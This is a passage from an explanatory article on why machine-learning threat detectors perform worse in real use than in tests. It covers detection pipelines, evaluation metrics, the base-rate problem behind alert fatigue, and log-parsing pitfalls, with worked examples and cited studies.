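# Limits of machine-learning threat detection: unstructured data, computing cost, and the gap between test scores and real use

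## How threat detectors work and how they are scored

A threat detector is a program that labels a file, an event or a message as malicious or benign. Antivirus products, spam filters and systems that watch company networks for intruders all contain detectors. The oldest kind follows rules that people wrote by hand. Many detectors now use machine learning, deriving their own rules from a large number of examples. In *Applying artificial intelligence in cybersecurity*, Marchal and Nawrotek (2024) date the use of machine learning in detection back about 25 years, to the first filters for spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). They rate its use against malicious software, or malware, as mature.

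Published tests routinely show commercial products and research prototypes catching over 99% of the malware in a standard collection, with very few false alarms. But *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested three published detection methods on recordings from real customers' computers, and they caught about half of the malware at best. The value of a score depends on what input the detector received, where in a product it sat, and what the score measured.

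### One attachment, from inbox to analyst

When an employee receives an e-mail with a Windows program attached, the security product checks the program with a staged pipeline. This is a series of detectors, ordered from least to most computation, in which each detector passes on only the items it can't decide. Vendors keep how their products work secret, so researchers infer the sequence of checks from public documentation. Kaya and colleagues did this, as did Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, and their reconstructions mostly agree.

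A mail filter may act before any of this, using only the text of the message. If the message gets through, the attachment meets a signature check. A signature is a pattern of bytes that an analyst has extracted from known malware, and the check immediately labels any file containing it as malicious. Products often pair this blocklist with an allowlist of hashes, which are short fingerprints, of files that the vendor knows to be harmless. The signature check takes hundredths of a second but misses most new malware, and attackers can make an old program look new by scrambling its bytes without changing its behaviour.

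Next comes a static model, which judges a program from its file without running it. The model reads the file's headers and contents and, in a fraction of a second, returns a score, usually an estimated probability that the file is malicious. The detector raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold that someone has to set. OBELISK, an open pipeline built by Ponte and colleagues, uses two thresholds, defined by a small number δ. A file that scores δ or less passes as benign, a file that scores 1 − δ or more counts as malware, and everything in between continues to the next stage. The largest δ they tried was about 0.037, so even then a file needed a score below 0.04 or above 0.96 to leave the pipeline here. With only the upper threshold, the pipeline could block obvious malware but would have to send every harmless program to the slowest stage.

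That slowest stage is behavioural analysis, which judges a program from what it does when it runs. The two reconstructions differ on where the program runs. Ponte and colleagues describe a sandbox, an isolated machine that runs suspicious programs and records their behaviour, which takes several seconds per file. Kaya and colleagues regard that delay as unacceptable on a user's machine. In their account, the file runs when the employee opens it, and a detector on the same machine analyses the trace, which records the files the program creates, the processes it starts and the entries it changes in the registry, where Windows keeps its settings. Any malware that gets this far is therefore already running. Ponte and colleagues also acknowledge that, with a cloud sandbox, malware that gets past the local checks may have time to do its damage before the sandbox returns a verdict.

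If the detector flags a file, the product may quarantine it, delete it or raise an alert. In a company, the alert goes to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that reviews alerts and responds to attacks. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes the usual division of labour. Junior analysts decide whether each alert is a false alarm, using other information such as how important the machine is. They pass serious cases to more senior colleagues for investigation and repair. The most experienced analysts handle major incidents and proactively search for intruders.

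Each stage passes on only the files it could not classify, so the behavioural model and the analyst get a harder mix than the signature check did. Good results on an ordinary collection of malware therefore don't establish that a detector can handle the files that earlier stages pass on.

### What the detectors read

Detectors read program files, logs, records of system activity, and text that people wrote, both along this route and elsewhere in a company's network. People in the field often call much of this material unstructured data, meaning data without fixed fields that a model can use directly. The body of an e-mail is unstructured, unlike a table of login times, but program files and logs are harder to classify.

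A Windows program follows a strict format called Portable Executable (PE). Headers at the front give the operating system what it needs to load the program, and a section table gives the location of the main content. Any tool can read those parts the same way in every valid file. The format does not restrict what the sections hold, which can be compiled code, images, text or anything else the developer put there. A file can also carry extra bytes after the last section, which Windows ignores when it loads the program.

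Logs, the running records that programs keep of events, have the same split within a single line. *The Syslog Protocol* (Gerhards, 2009) sets out the standard for one widespread kind. One of its sample messages records a failed attempt to become "root", the account with full control of a Unix system. The line opens with the priority number 34, which combines the code for security messages (4, multiplied by 8) with the code for a critical condition (2). The version number, the time to the millisecond, the machine name and the application name follow, and then the free-form message: 'su root' failed for lonvick on /dev/pts/8. Only the free-form message shows who made the attempt and whether it worked. The standard also has an optional slot for named values, which this sample leaves empty. The slot is fragile, because one stray space between two blocks of values pushes the second block into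 the free-form message. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) describes logs as "neither unstructured strings nor clean tables", with a separate dialect for each source.

The definition therefore works better on the parts of an input than on the whole. Detection depends on how much of the evidence of malice is in the fixed part, and the four kinds of input rank roughly as follows by that measure.

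| Input | Fixed part | Free part | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| System activity | Type of action, process, file or address | Order and mix of many actions | Most structured |
| Logs | Time, machine, application | The message | Mixed |
| Program files | Headers, section table | Code, resources, extra bytes | Mixed, mostly free |
| Human text | Sender and date, at most | Everything else | Unstructured |

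A sandbox report usually labels every value, but Ponte and colleagues point out that no fixed list of features captures it well. A single run can produce a great many low-level events, most of them noise, and harmless programs often do the same things as malicious ones. Researchers commonly treat these reports as a kind of language and process them with methods for text.

### Models, and how they learn

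Detection models fall into three broad kinds, which differ mainly in who chooses the features they examine. For decision trees and similar classifiers, an expert chooses them. The best-known feature list for Windows programs is EMBER, which covers header data, the properties of each section, the functions a program imports and exports, and statistics on its bytes and strings. These features usually go into a gradient-boosted decision tree model, which is a long series of small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

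Neural networks on raw input don't need the list. MalConv, a well-known example, reads about two million bytes of a file in order, and training sets its roughly one million adjustable numbers to capture whatever patterns separate the examples. This saves expert labour but does not always produce a better detector. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) trained 30 detectors on the same 600,000 or so Windows programs and ranked them on detection, ageing, resistance to attack and speed, and the tree model on EMBER features came first.

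Large language models are also neural networks, but developers train them on enormous amounts of general text and code, and they can follow written instructions. Users can ask one about a file without first training it on malware. The model needs text as input, so a program first goes through a decompiler, which turns machine code back into something like source code, or through a tool that writes a report on the file. Getting a usable score from the model takes extra work. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026), which tests a new family of models on Windows malware, tries several ways. One uses the probability that the model gives in response to a single question about the verdict. Another asks 32 small questions about the file's behaviour and combines the answers with a tree-based classifier. A third skips the answers and trains a classifier on the model's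 internal representation of the input.

Detectors differ in how they learn, whatever kind of model they use. Supervised detection needs labelled examples of both malicious and benign items, while anomaly detection needs only a record of normal activity and flags whatever departs from it. Anomaly detection could therefore catch an attack nobody has seen before, but Marchal and Nawrotek note that most anomalies are not malicious. An employee logging in from a hotel abroad, for example, is unusual but usually innocent. In *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026), an anomaly detector did no better than simple baselines at detecting the activity of a red team, security staff who attack an organisation as an exercise. The test covered one data set and one configuration, so it is weak evidence about anomaly detection in general.

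A language model can also work as an anomaly detector. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a piece of text, to flag suspicious log entries. Many other methods first build a provenance graph, which shows which processes, files and network connections acted on which others. These methods can be very accurate, but building the graph takes computing time and delays detection.

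### Counting hits and false alarms

Take an invented test of 10,000 files, of which 1,000 are malicious.

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Benign | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |

- The true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of malicious files that the detector flags: 900 / 1,000 = 90%.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign files that it flags: 90 / 9,000 = 1%.
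- Precision is the share of its flags that are right: 900 / 990, or about 91%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.909 × 0.9 / (0.909 + 0.9), or about 0.90.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 98.1% here. It is a poor guide because a detector that never flagged anything would still reach 90%. Precision and F1 also depend on the base rate, the share of all items that are malicious. As attacks become rarer, precision falls even when TPR and FPR stay the same.

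A test set made up mostly of malicious events can also inflate a detector's scores. In *Utilisation of Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Capabilities*, Edris (2025) applies the standard formulas to a synthetic set of 1,000 events, 900 of them malicious. A program that flagged all 1,000 would have a precision of 90%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.95. The best F1 Edris reports for any single machine is 0.82.

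All the figures in the table belong to one threshold. Raising it reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more malware. Researchers often fix the FPR, commonly at 1%, and report the TPR at that point. They may instead report the AUC (also AUROC), the chance that a random malicious item scores above a random benign one, which does not depend on a threshold. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a TPR of 1% at 1% FPR. The two measures can give very different impressions of the same detector. When Kaya and colleagues trained a detector on sandbox recordings and tested it on recordings from users' machines, the AUC was 78%, but the detector caught under 17% of the malware at 1% FPR. An AUC averages over every possible threshold, including many that would produce more false alarms than a SOC could handle.

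These scores don't measure operational performance, which is how a detector does on live data: how much malicious activity it catches, how many alerts it sends to analysts, how long it takes to raise them, and what it costs to run. Improving one of these can worsen another. Ponte and colleagues' EXE-Bench averages four measures, including speed on an ordinary processor, into one score. It includes speed because most laptops lack the graphics chips that make neural networks fast. Leaving speed out moves one detector from 22nd place to 4th. Any single ranking depends on a choice about what matters that the ranking itself doesn't show, and a bank and a small office might reasonably choose differently.

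### Three claims about the shortfall

Researchers offer three main explanations for why detectors perform worse in real use than their published scores suggest. Each remains a claim, with some evidence against it or some doubt about what the evidence means.

One claimed limit of machine learning is that it handles unstructured data poorly. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) is designed on the assumption that large language models perform poorly on noisy data, so it filters logs before a model reads them. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) found that models recovered only a quarter to a third of the labelled indicators (the concrete traces an attack leaves) from threat-intelligence reports, which describe attacks in prose. However, Marchal and Nawrotek credit deep learning with substantial advances in phishing detection, which they attribute to its ability to take raw text.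 The weakness may depend more on the task than on the lack of fixed fields.

One claim is that capable models need too much computing power to run on everything. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* is designed on the principle that language models are too slow for large volumes of raw logs, and *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of the field, describes hybrid systems that avoid running one on every log line. Edris also lists memory and labelled data among the resources needed. Speed depends heavily on the model, though. The speed results in EXE-Bench work out to about 0.14 seconds per file for the tree model and 0.02 seconds for MalConv. Detectors that vote over many altered copies of each file, a defence against tampering, needed roughly two to five seconds.

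The remaining claim is that test scores do not carry over to real use. The starkest figures come from Kaya and colleagues, who found that methods that catch about 95% of malware at 1% FPR in a sandbox caught about 17% on users' machines, and about 49% after training on recordings from such machines. In SOCs, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) finds that models from one centre consistently fail to generalise to others, partly because they learn local quirks, such as one machine always being harmless because it is the company's own scanner. Detectors also seem to do worse on newer files. In EXE-Bench, the tree model's F1 fell from 0.99 on files from its training period to 0.78 on later ones, and MalConv's fell from 0.99 to 0.52. But the later files also came from a different collection, so it is unclear how much of each drop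 is due to age and how much to the change of source.

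## Why rare attacks make accurate detectors produce mostly false alarms

A detector that did as well in real use as in its tests could still be wrong about almost every alert it raised, because almost everything that happens on a computer network is harmless. Stefan Axelsson (1999) worked out how large this effect is in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He began with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because there are so many more healthy people that false positives far outnumber true ones. Ignoring how rare the disease is when judging such a test is called the base-rate fallacy.

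### From error rates to precision

Call the base rate π. Out of N events, πN are malicious, and the detector flags TPR × πN of them. The other (1 − π)N are benign, and it flags FPR × (1 − π)N of those. When these numbers go into the formula for precision, N cancels out:

precision = (TPR × π) / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

If a company records a million events a day, ten of them malicious, a detector with a true-positive rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1% will catch 9.9 of the ten on average. It will also flag 1% of the 999,990 benign events, or about 10,000. By Bayes' rule, its precision (the share of alerts that are real) is therefore 9.9 / 10,010, or roughly 0.1%, so an analyst would have to open about a thousand alerts to find each malicious event.

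The ratio of true to false alerts is (TPR / FPR) × π / (1 − π). A precision of one half requires a ratio of 1, so the FPR in the example would have to fall by a factor of a thousand, to about 0.001%. Raising the TPR would help much less, since detecting every attack at the same FPR would add only 0.1 true alerts per day. Accepting more missed attacks to reduce false alarms can be well worthwhile. A detector that caught only half of the malicious events at an FPR of 0.001% would raise five true alerts and ten false ones per day.

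Axelsson's own example was a small site with a few dozen users. He assumed it would produce a million audit records and suffer two intrusions a day, each touching about ten records. With an FPR of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of the alarms would be real if the detector caught everything, and 58% if it caught 70%. If the site's one security officer received 100 false alarms a day, there would be at most two real ones alongside them, a precision of about 2%. Axelsson thought the officer would soon learn to ignore the alarm. He also doubted that any detector could reach an FPR of 1 in 100,000 while still catching half or more of the intrusions. The base rate was his guess, and he called for measurements to replace it.

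Bayes' rule also gives the chance that an unflagged event is harmless, which is always very high when attacks are rare. In the example, about one in ten million unflagged events is malicious. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because 99,999 out of every 100,000 events were harmless to begin with.

### Why accuracy and AUC miss the problem

By accuracy, the detector in the example (99%) loses to a program that never raises an alert (99.999%).

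AUC doesn't change with the base rate, but it averages over all false-positive rates, and only a tiny slice of that range matters here. A detector that caught no attacks at false-positive rates below 0.1% and every attack at higher rates would have an AUC of 0.999, yet it would be useless to a SOC that could tolerate a rate of only 0.01%.

*A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (November 2026) found that its best detector, S1Mal, reached an AUC of 0.9946. S1Mal combines a model's answers about a file's behaviour with the model's internal representation of the file. With a threshold meant to give a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1%, it caught 93.47% of the malware at an actual FPR of 1.45%. At 0.1%, it caught 59.15%. A simpler detector in the study had a slightly higher AUC, 0.9956, but caught at most 46.59% at 0.1%. Someone choosing by AUC would have picked the worse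 detector for any setting where false alarms must be rare.

In the S1Mal study's test set, 4,703 of the 10,829 files were malware. Putting S1Mal's rates into Bayes' rule gives the following precision at different base rates.

| Share of files that are malicious | Precision at 1.45% FPR | Precision at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 43% (the test set) | 98% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 39% | 86% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 37% |
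| 1 in 100,000 | 0.06% | 0.6% |

The detector is the same in every row, and which row applies depends on where the detector is used. A mail gateway that scans attachments from strangers probably encounters a much higher share of malware than a program that checks every file on every laptop.

### Why very low false positive rates are hard to measure

The 0.1% column is also uncertain. S1Mal's test had 6,126 benign files, so an FPR of 0.1% means about six false alarms. That count varies by chance, and six is compatible with a long-run average of about two to thirteen false alarms per test of this size, or a true FPR of roughly 0.04% to 0.2%.

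To measure an FPR to within about 10%, a tester needs around 100 false alarms, because the random error in a count is roughly its square root. At an FPR of 0.001%, that takes about ten million benign items. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.001% takes fewer: 300,000 benign items without a single false alarm. Even that is more than the 198,461 benign files in the collection that the S1Mal researchers drew on. The items must also be independent of each other. Twenty versions of one installer are closer to one item than to twenty, so the researchers kept all versions of a program in the same part of their data.

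Setting the threshold is a separate source of error. The researchers took the 0.1% result from the test files themselves, but a company has to set its threshold beforehand, using benign files it already has. The researchers set the 1% threshold in this more realistic way, based on 27 false positives among 2,785 files, and the detectors they compared then had false-positive rates between 0.95% and 1.91% on new files. They estimate that setting a 0.1% threshold this way would require tens of thousands of benign files.

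In some detectors, the false-positive rate unintentionally depends on how much data was used to set the alert threshold. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, audited detectors that work on provenance graphs. A common rule in these detectors is to raise an alert on anything that scores above the highest score from a period of normal activity. If that period produced N scores and later activity resembles it, a new benign item exceeds the maximum with probability 1 / (N + 1). A small N therefore means a high false-positive rate, however good the model is. When Moon and colleagues left one trained detector unchanged but set its threshold using only part of its day of normal activity, the median number of false positives rose from 2 to 464.

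The audit also found that the detector ThreaTrace had a reported precision of 0.938 on one data set, although only seven of its 994 alarms (0.7%) fell on items labelled as part of the attack. The scoring counted labelled items within two steps of an alarm in the graph as correct detections, so 994 alarms produced 12,847 of them. An analyst reading the alarms would see a precision closer to 0.7%.

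### What analysts say about their alerts

In 2013 attackers installed malware on the network of Target, a US retailer, to steal customers' card details. Target's new detection product raised an alarm about the malware. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm on to the security team in Minneapolis, which took no action. The product could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that feature off.

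In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) use this case to introduce a study of how SOC staff think about alarms. They surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. The title comes from a lead analyst who put the share of false positives at 99% and added, "we still have to look at them". That is one person's estimate, and estimates in the survey varied widely. One respondent found one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, while another found 50 in every 200.

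The interviews also showed that the analysts used "false positive" for two things. A false alarm is an alert with no security-related event behind it, such as one from a badly written rule. A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matches its rule, but on activity that has a legitimate explanation. For example, rules that detect outdated versions of Java fire constantly at companies that knowingly run old Java and accept it. One customer sold a product whose name contained the words "drop table", a database command that attackers use, and every sale set off an alert. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that the analyst's 99% consisted mostly of benign triggers. This may explain why an earlier interview study found, to the surprise of many academics, that SOC staff did not regard false positives as a major problem.

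False alarms and benign triggers both count as false positives in Bayes' rule, but they need different remedies. Better rules or a better model can remove false alarms. A benign trigger is technically the same activity as an attack, so telling them apart requires knowledge about the organisation, such as which machine belongs to the hired security testers.

The best measurement of the mix comes from Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, who analysed 115.6 million network alerts from the SOC of a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. For the last 20 months they sorted the 14.4 million alerts by cause:

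- 49% were benign triggers, at the least.
- 27% were attack attempts that failed.
- 24% had no cause that the researchers could establish.
- 0.01%, or 1,114 alerts, belonged to successful attacks.

Those 1,114 alerts came from three attacks, and 1,101 of them came from one break-in through a badly configured database. The SOC's systems automatically blocked 45% of all alerts, which left 13,764 a day for a team of nine. If all nine had worked an eight-hour shift every day, each would have had about 19 seconds per alert.

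These data come from only one of the monitoring tools at a single research centre with an unusually open network. Other organisations report very different volumes. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) cites a median of roughly 100 alerts a day, with the largest organisations near 1,000, and also cites reports of well over 10,000. It notes that no standard benchmark exists. The figures probably differ partly because some count every rule that fires and others count only the alerts that reach an analyst after filtering.

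Survey results suggest that the burden of false positives is not shrinking. The *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) polled about 300 practitioners, and 73% named false positives as a main challenge in detecting threats, up from 64% a year earlier. The share who met them "very frequently", defined as more than 80%, rose from 13% to 20%. The security vendor Rapid7 sponsored the survey, and the questions did not separate false alarms from benign triggers.

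### Testing the argument

Axelsson's argument, extended to the SOC, has four premises:

1. Malicious items are a very small share of the items that a detector judges.
2. The detector's FPR is not correspondingly small.
3. Analysts can check only a limited number of alerts.
4. Analysts come to distrust a detector that is nearly always wrong.

The first two imply, by Bayes' rule, that most alerts are false. The other two are needed to further conclude that some attacks will go unanswered even though a detector caught them.

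The supercomputing data support the claim that successful attacks are rare, but failed attempts are common, and a detector's base rate depends on whether the tester counts them as malicious. The claim about the FPR holds for present detectors but not necessarily for all detectors. A narrow rule can have a very low FPR, but it misses anything that doesn't match it. The limit on checking alerts matters only where a person has to check them. When the supercomputing centre's router automatically blocks an address that scans its network, a mistake does little harm, and well over a third of the alerts it handled this way were benign triggers. Automatically deleting a file on a payroll server by mistake could do much more harm.

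The most common reply is that all of this is true, but nobody needs to read alerts one at a time because software can group them or pass them to a second detector.

### Grouping alerts

Suppose the million events in the earlier example come from 1,000 machines, and all ten malicious events happen on one of them. At an FPR of 1%, every machine has about ten false alerts a day, so grouping alerts by machine would still flag all 1,000. But the attacked machine has about twenty alerts, and by chance only three or four other machines will have that many. An analyst who starts with the machine that has the most alerts would probably find the attack within the first few machines. With the same detector, precision rises from 0.1% of alerts to perhaps 20% of machines with about twenty or more alerts.

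The example assumes that false alerts fall evenly and at random, and that an attack causes several alerts. Neither assumption always holds. Some machines constantly have many false alerts. At the supercomputing centre, 2.3% of the targeted addresses drew 55% of the alerts about attempted attacks. The three successful attacks produced 1,101, 12 and 1 alerts. Counting alerts per machine would have made the database break-in stand out, but not the insider's cryptocurrency mining, which produced its one alert on a day with 24,920 others.

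Better grouping methods use more than the count. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that many security operations centers already use, which gives each alert a risk score. The paper's version raises the score when a machine or user has had many recent alerts or many different kinds, when the alert type is rare, when its rule has a high severity level, and when the alert does not recur on a regular schedule. It needs no training and very little computing. Across eight data sets, it ranked alerts with an average AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for sorting by severity level alone.

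That is a large improvement, although AUC has the same weakness as before, and four of the five environments behind the data were test networks. Companies that use risk-based alerting also report improvements. One company reported cutting its "false positive rate" from 78% to 48%, which almost certainly means the share of alerts that were false. Uetz and colleagues treat these reports as anecdotes.

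Grouping alerts can also destroy evidence. The monitoring tool at the supercomputing centre merged the alerts from each scan into one summary and dropped the list of machines scanned. Yang and colleagues could identify the target in only 52% of the alerts and had to recover the other targets from connection logs, which the centre deletes after two years.

### Adding a second stage

If the two stages make their mistakes independently, a second detector greatly increases precision. With the same error rates as the first, a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1%, it receives about ten true and 10,000 false alerts and passes on 9.8 true and 100 false, so precision rises from 0.1% to 9%. A third such detector would raise it to about 90%.

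A second detector helps less when it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Its relevant FPR is the rate on benign events that already fooled the first detector, which are not typical benign events. If it wrongly flags half of them, 5,000 false alerts remain and precision only doubles, to 0.2%. This is likely when both detectors use the same evidence or were trained on the same examples. It is most likely with benign triggers, because a second look at the same event will find the same suspicious activity. The gain is larger when the second stage has new information, such as a list of approved scanners, a record of planned changes, or what else happened on that machine.

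S1Mal shows that combining two partly different readings of the same file can improve detection. The model's internal representation alone detected 46.59% of the malware at 0.1% FPR, and adding the answers about behaviour raised this to 59.15%. AUC barely rose, from 0.9943 to 0.9946.

Language models that can search logs are an obvious candidate for the second stage, and SOCs are already experimenting with them. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that 79% of 444 respondents use some form of AI or machine learning, though only 36% have made it part of a defined workflow. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of having a model investigate an alert and decide whether to close it, using 1,247 alerts from a simulated company network. All five closed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. When a model's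 searches returned nothing, it tended to treat that as evidence that the alert was harmless, and in those cases four of the five methods closed at least 88% of the attack alerts.

Asking the model to check its own decisions made them worse. One self-review method corrected 16 wrong decisions but overturned 79 right ones, and another corrected 25 but overturned 132. The review happened in the same context as the original decision and mostly reinterpreted existing evidence, so it was hardly independent. Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which a separate agent challenges each proposed decision, and another agent judges the dispute and can ask for more evidence. With the same model, this system closed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

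This is good evidence that separating the stages helps, but weaker evidence of how many false alarms would remain in practice, because attack alerts made up 18% of the test. By the published figures, the system escalated about 12 of the 1,022 benign alerts, an FPR of around 1.2%. At that rate, the 13,764 daily alerts left over at the supercomputing centre would produce about 160 false escalations a day, in a SOC that had three successful attacks in 20 months. Nine people could handle 160 alerts a day but not 13,764, so the system would still help even with a precision of around 1%. The test was also easier than it appears, because two rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no benign ones. A filter that escalated only the alerts from those two rules would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms.

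Later stages also cannot catch attacks that the first stage missed. Yang and colleagues could compare eleven successful attacks with the alert data, and four of those had set off no relevant network alert.

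## Reading logs: from lines of text to a judgement

Many first-stage detectors analyze logs. According to Habibzadeh and colleagues, the tools that collect logs from across a company rely mainly on rules, thresholds and signatures. Machine learning might find some of what these methods miss, and there are too many logs for people to read by hand. *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (Le and Zhang, 2022) cites a figure of 120 to 200 million lines an hour for Alibaba's cloud systems.

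The usual machine-learning detector parses each line into a template, groups the lines, turns each group into numbers and scores it. Every step discards something. Here are three invented lines from a company's file server:

```
02:14:07 files01 Accepted password for anna from 10.0.4.17
02:14:31 files01 Sent 20480 bytes to 10.0.4.30
02:15:02 files01 Sent 8589934592 bytes to 203.0.113.50
```

Addresses that begin with 10 belong to the company's own network. The last line records more than eight gigabytes going to an outside address at 2:15 a.m. In this example, someone has stolen Anna's password and is copying the company's files.

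### Parsing lines into templates

A log template is the fixed wording of a message, with placeholders for the values that change. A parser works out the templates from the log lines. Researchers commonly strip the time and the machine name first and keep only the message, which for Anna's session removes the hour. Nyyssölä, Mäntylä and Wang (2026), in *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs*, found no earlier study of whether stripping these fields helps detectors that learn without labels. They expected the fields to be usually noise but occasionally useful.

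*FAME* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes Drain, which Pinjia He and colleagues published in 2017, as the dominant parser for live logs. Drain sorts messages with a tree of fixed depth, so the search stays short however many templates there are.

1. Drain counts the words in the message and goes to the branch for that length. The login message has six words and the two transfer messages have five.
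2. It then follows the first word, or the first few, depending on the depth setting. Both transfer messages go to "Sent". Words that contain digits share one wildcard branch, because otherwise every number would create its own.
3. At the end of the branch, it compares the message with each template there and calculates the share of positions that hold the same word.
4. If the best match reaches a set minimum, the message joins that template, and a placeholder replaces every word that differs. If not, the message starts a new template.

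If the first transfer has already started a template, the second matches it in three of five positions ("Sent", "bytes" and "to"), a similarity of 0.6. Wang and colleagues set the minimum for joining a template at 0.5, and Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, set it at 0.4. Under either setting the second message joins, and the template becomes `Sent * bytes to *`. The two transfers now count as the same event, and placeholders have replaced the size and the destination, which were the only signs of theft in the message.

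A parser can discard meaningful words as well as variable values. `Antivirus service started` and `Antivirus service stopped` match in two of their three words, so Drain would merge them into `Antivirus service *`. An attacker who switched off the antivirus program would then produce the same event as an ordinary restart.

A more accurate parser doesn't reliably make a better detector. Le and Zhang ran the same detectors behind four parsers. DeepLog, which predicts the next template from the ones before it, reached an F1 of 0.609 on one supercomputer's logs with Drain and 0.755 with another parser, IPLoM. LogRobust, which uses the meaning of the words in each template, did better with Drain on another supercomputer's logs (0.967 against 0.833). Le and Zhang's explanation is that Drain often splits one message type into several templates, which lowers the accuracy of a model that identifies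 templates only by number. Nyyssölä and colleagues tried 672 combinations of data, model and preparation. Parsing helped on some datasets and hurt on others, and they concluded that no recommendation holds for all of them.

### Grouping and scoring

Most detectors judge groups of lines, called windows. A window may be a fixed number of lines or a fixed length of time, and successive windows may overlap. A session window collects all lines that share an identifier, such as one user's login. If Anna's three lines form a session, the detector receives the sequence login, transfer, transfer. Some detectors keep only the counts, one login and two transfers, which are probably the same in thousands of honest sessions.

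A fixed window can cut a slow attack into pieces that each look harmless. Scoring a session only when it ends can delay the alert until after the theft is over. An alert on a window also doesn't show which line caused it. In one production system that Wang and colleagues describe, an engineer spent about two and a half hours reviewing roughly 300 lines for every false alarm.

Grouping also changes the base rate, because a group counts as anomalous if any line in it does. In BGL, a collection of 4.7 million log lines from a Blue Gene/L supercomputer, 7.3% of the lines are anomalous. Xiao and colleagues and Le and Zhang found that 10% of its 100-line windows, about 18% of its one-hour windows and 45% of its per-machine sessions are anomalous. DeepLog's F1 on BGL was 0.426 with one-hour windows in time order and 0.998 with shuffled per-machine sessions.

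DeepLog learns from normal logs and flags events it did not predict. LogRobust learns from labelled examples of both normal and abnormal logs. Simpler detectors compare a session's event counts with those of past sessions. All of them would probably treat Anna's session as normal, since neither its events nor their order is unusual. Checking the values in the logs requires a separate model, which DeepLog's original design included. But such a model needs enough normal examples of each template to learn what is typical, and Xiao and colleagues' parser found 2,746 templates in BGL alone.

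### When an update changes the wording

Suppose a software update changes the transfer message to `Sent 20480 bytes to host 10.0.4.30`. The message now has six words, so Drain sends it to a different branch, where it starts a new template. A person would hardly notice the extra word, but the detector now receives an unknown event instead of a file transfer. If it flags unknown events, every transfer raises an alert, and if it ignores them, it no longer monitors transfers.

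DeepLog flags log events that did not appear in its training data. When Le and Zhang trained it on the first 80% of BGL and tested it on the rest, it caught 98.8% of the anomalous one-hour windows but also flagged 56% of the normal ones. When they shuffled the windows before splitting them into training and test sets, so that the training data included events from every period, DeepLog's F1 rose from 0.426 to 0.927.

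New wording is common in logs. Le and Zhang cite a finding that 30.3% of logs in Microsoft's online services had changed in the latest version. Xiao and colleagues split the BGL logs at the 70% mark, by which point their parser had found 1,524 templates. Another 1,222 appeared in the remaining 30%, and 418 of those contained no words from the earlier vocabulary. More than half of the anomalous windows in the later period included at least one new template. Some of these templates come from new kinds of fault rather than reworded messages, so treating all unknown events as harmless would be as bad as flagging them all.

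### Unusual activity and malicious activity

Even a perfect anomaly detector would not be an attack detector, as Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). Their paper is about network traffic, but its reasoning applies just as well to logs. They began by asking why hardly anyone ran machine-learning intrusion detectors on real networks, when researchers had published many of them and machine learning was doing well at product recommendations and spam filtering.

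Their explanation was that machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble its examples. An anomaly detector has no examples of attacks, whereas a spam filter learns from examples of spam. The detector works only in a closed world, where its examples cover every kind of normal activity, but real networks are too varied for anyone to collect such a set.

Sommer and Paxson used the term "semantic gap" for the distance between finding something unusual and giving an operator a report they can act on. If Anna edits videos and is sending a finished film to a client, her third line is as unusual as a theft but harmless. A theft is not unusual if the thief copies a few files a day during office hours. Turning an anomaly score into a verdict takes the same knowledge of the company that analysts need to dismiss a benign trigger.

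They advised researchers, before choosing a model, to pick one kind of attack and work out why its traces should differ from normal activity. This is sensible, but it makes a system much less likely to catch entirely new attacks. Detection in practice still largely matches their description. Habibzadeh and colleagues note that Snort and Suricata, two widely used network monitors, still rely mainly on signatures by default. Zeek, which can also model normal behaviour, has fewer ready-made rules and a less active community writing them.

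### What the standard datasets contain

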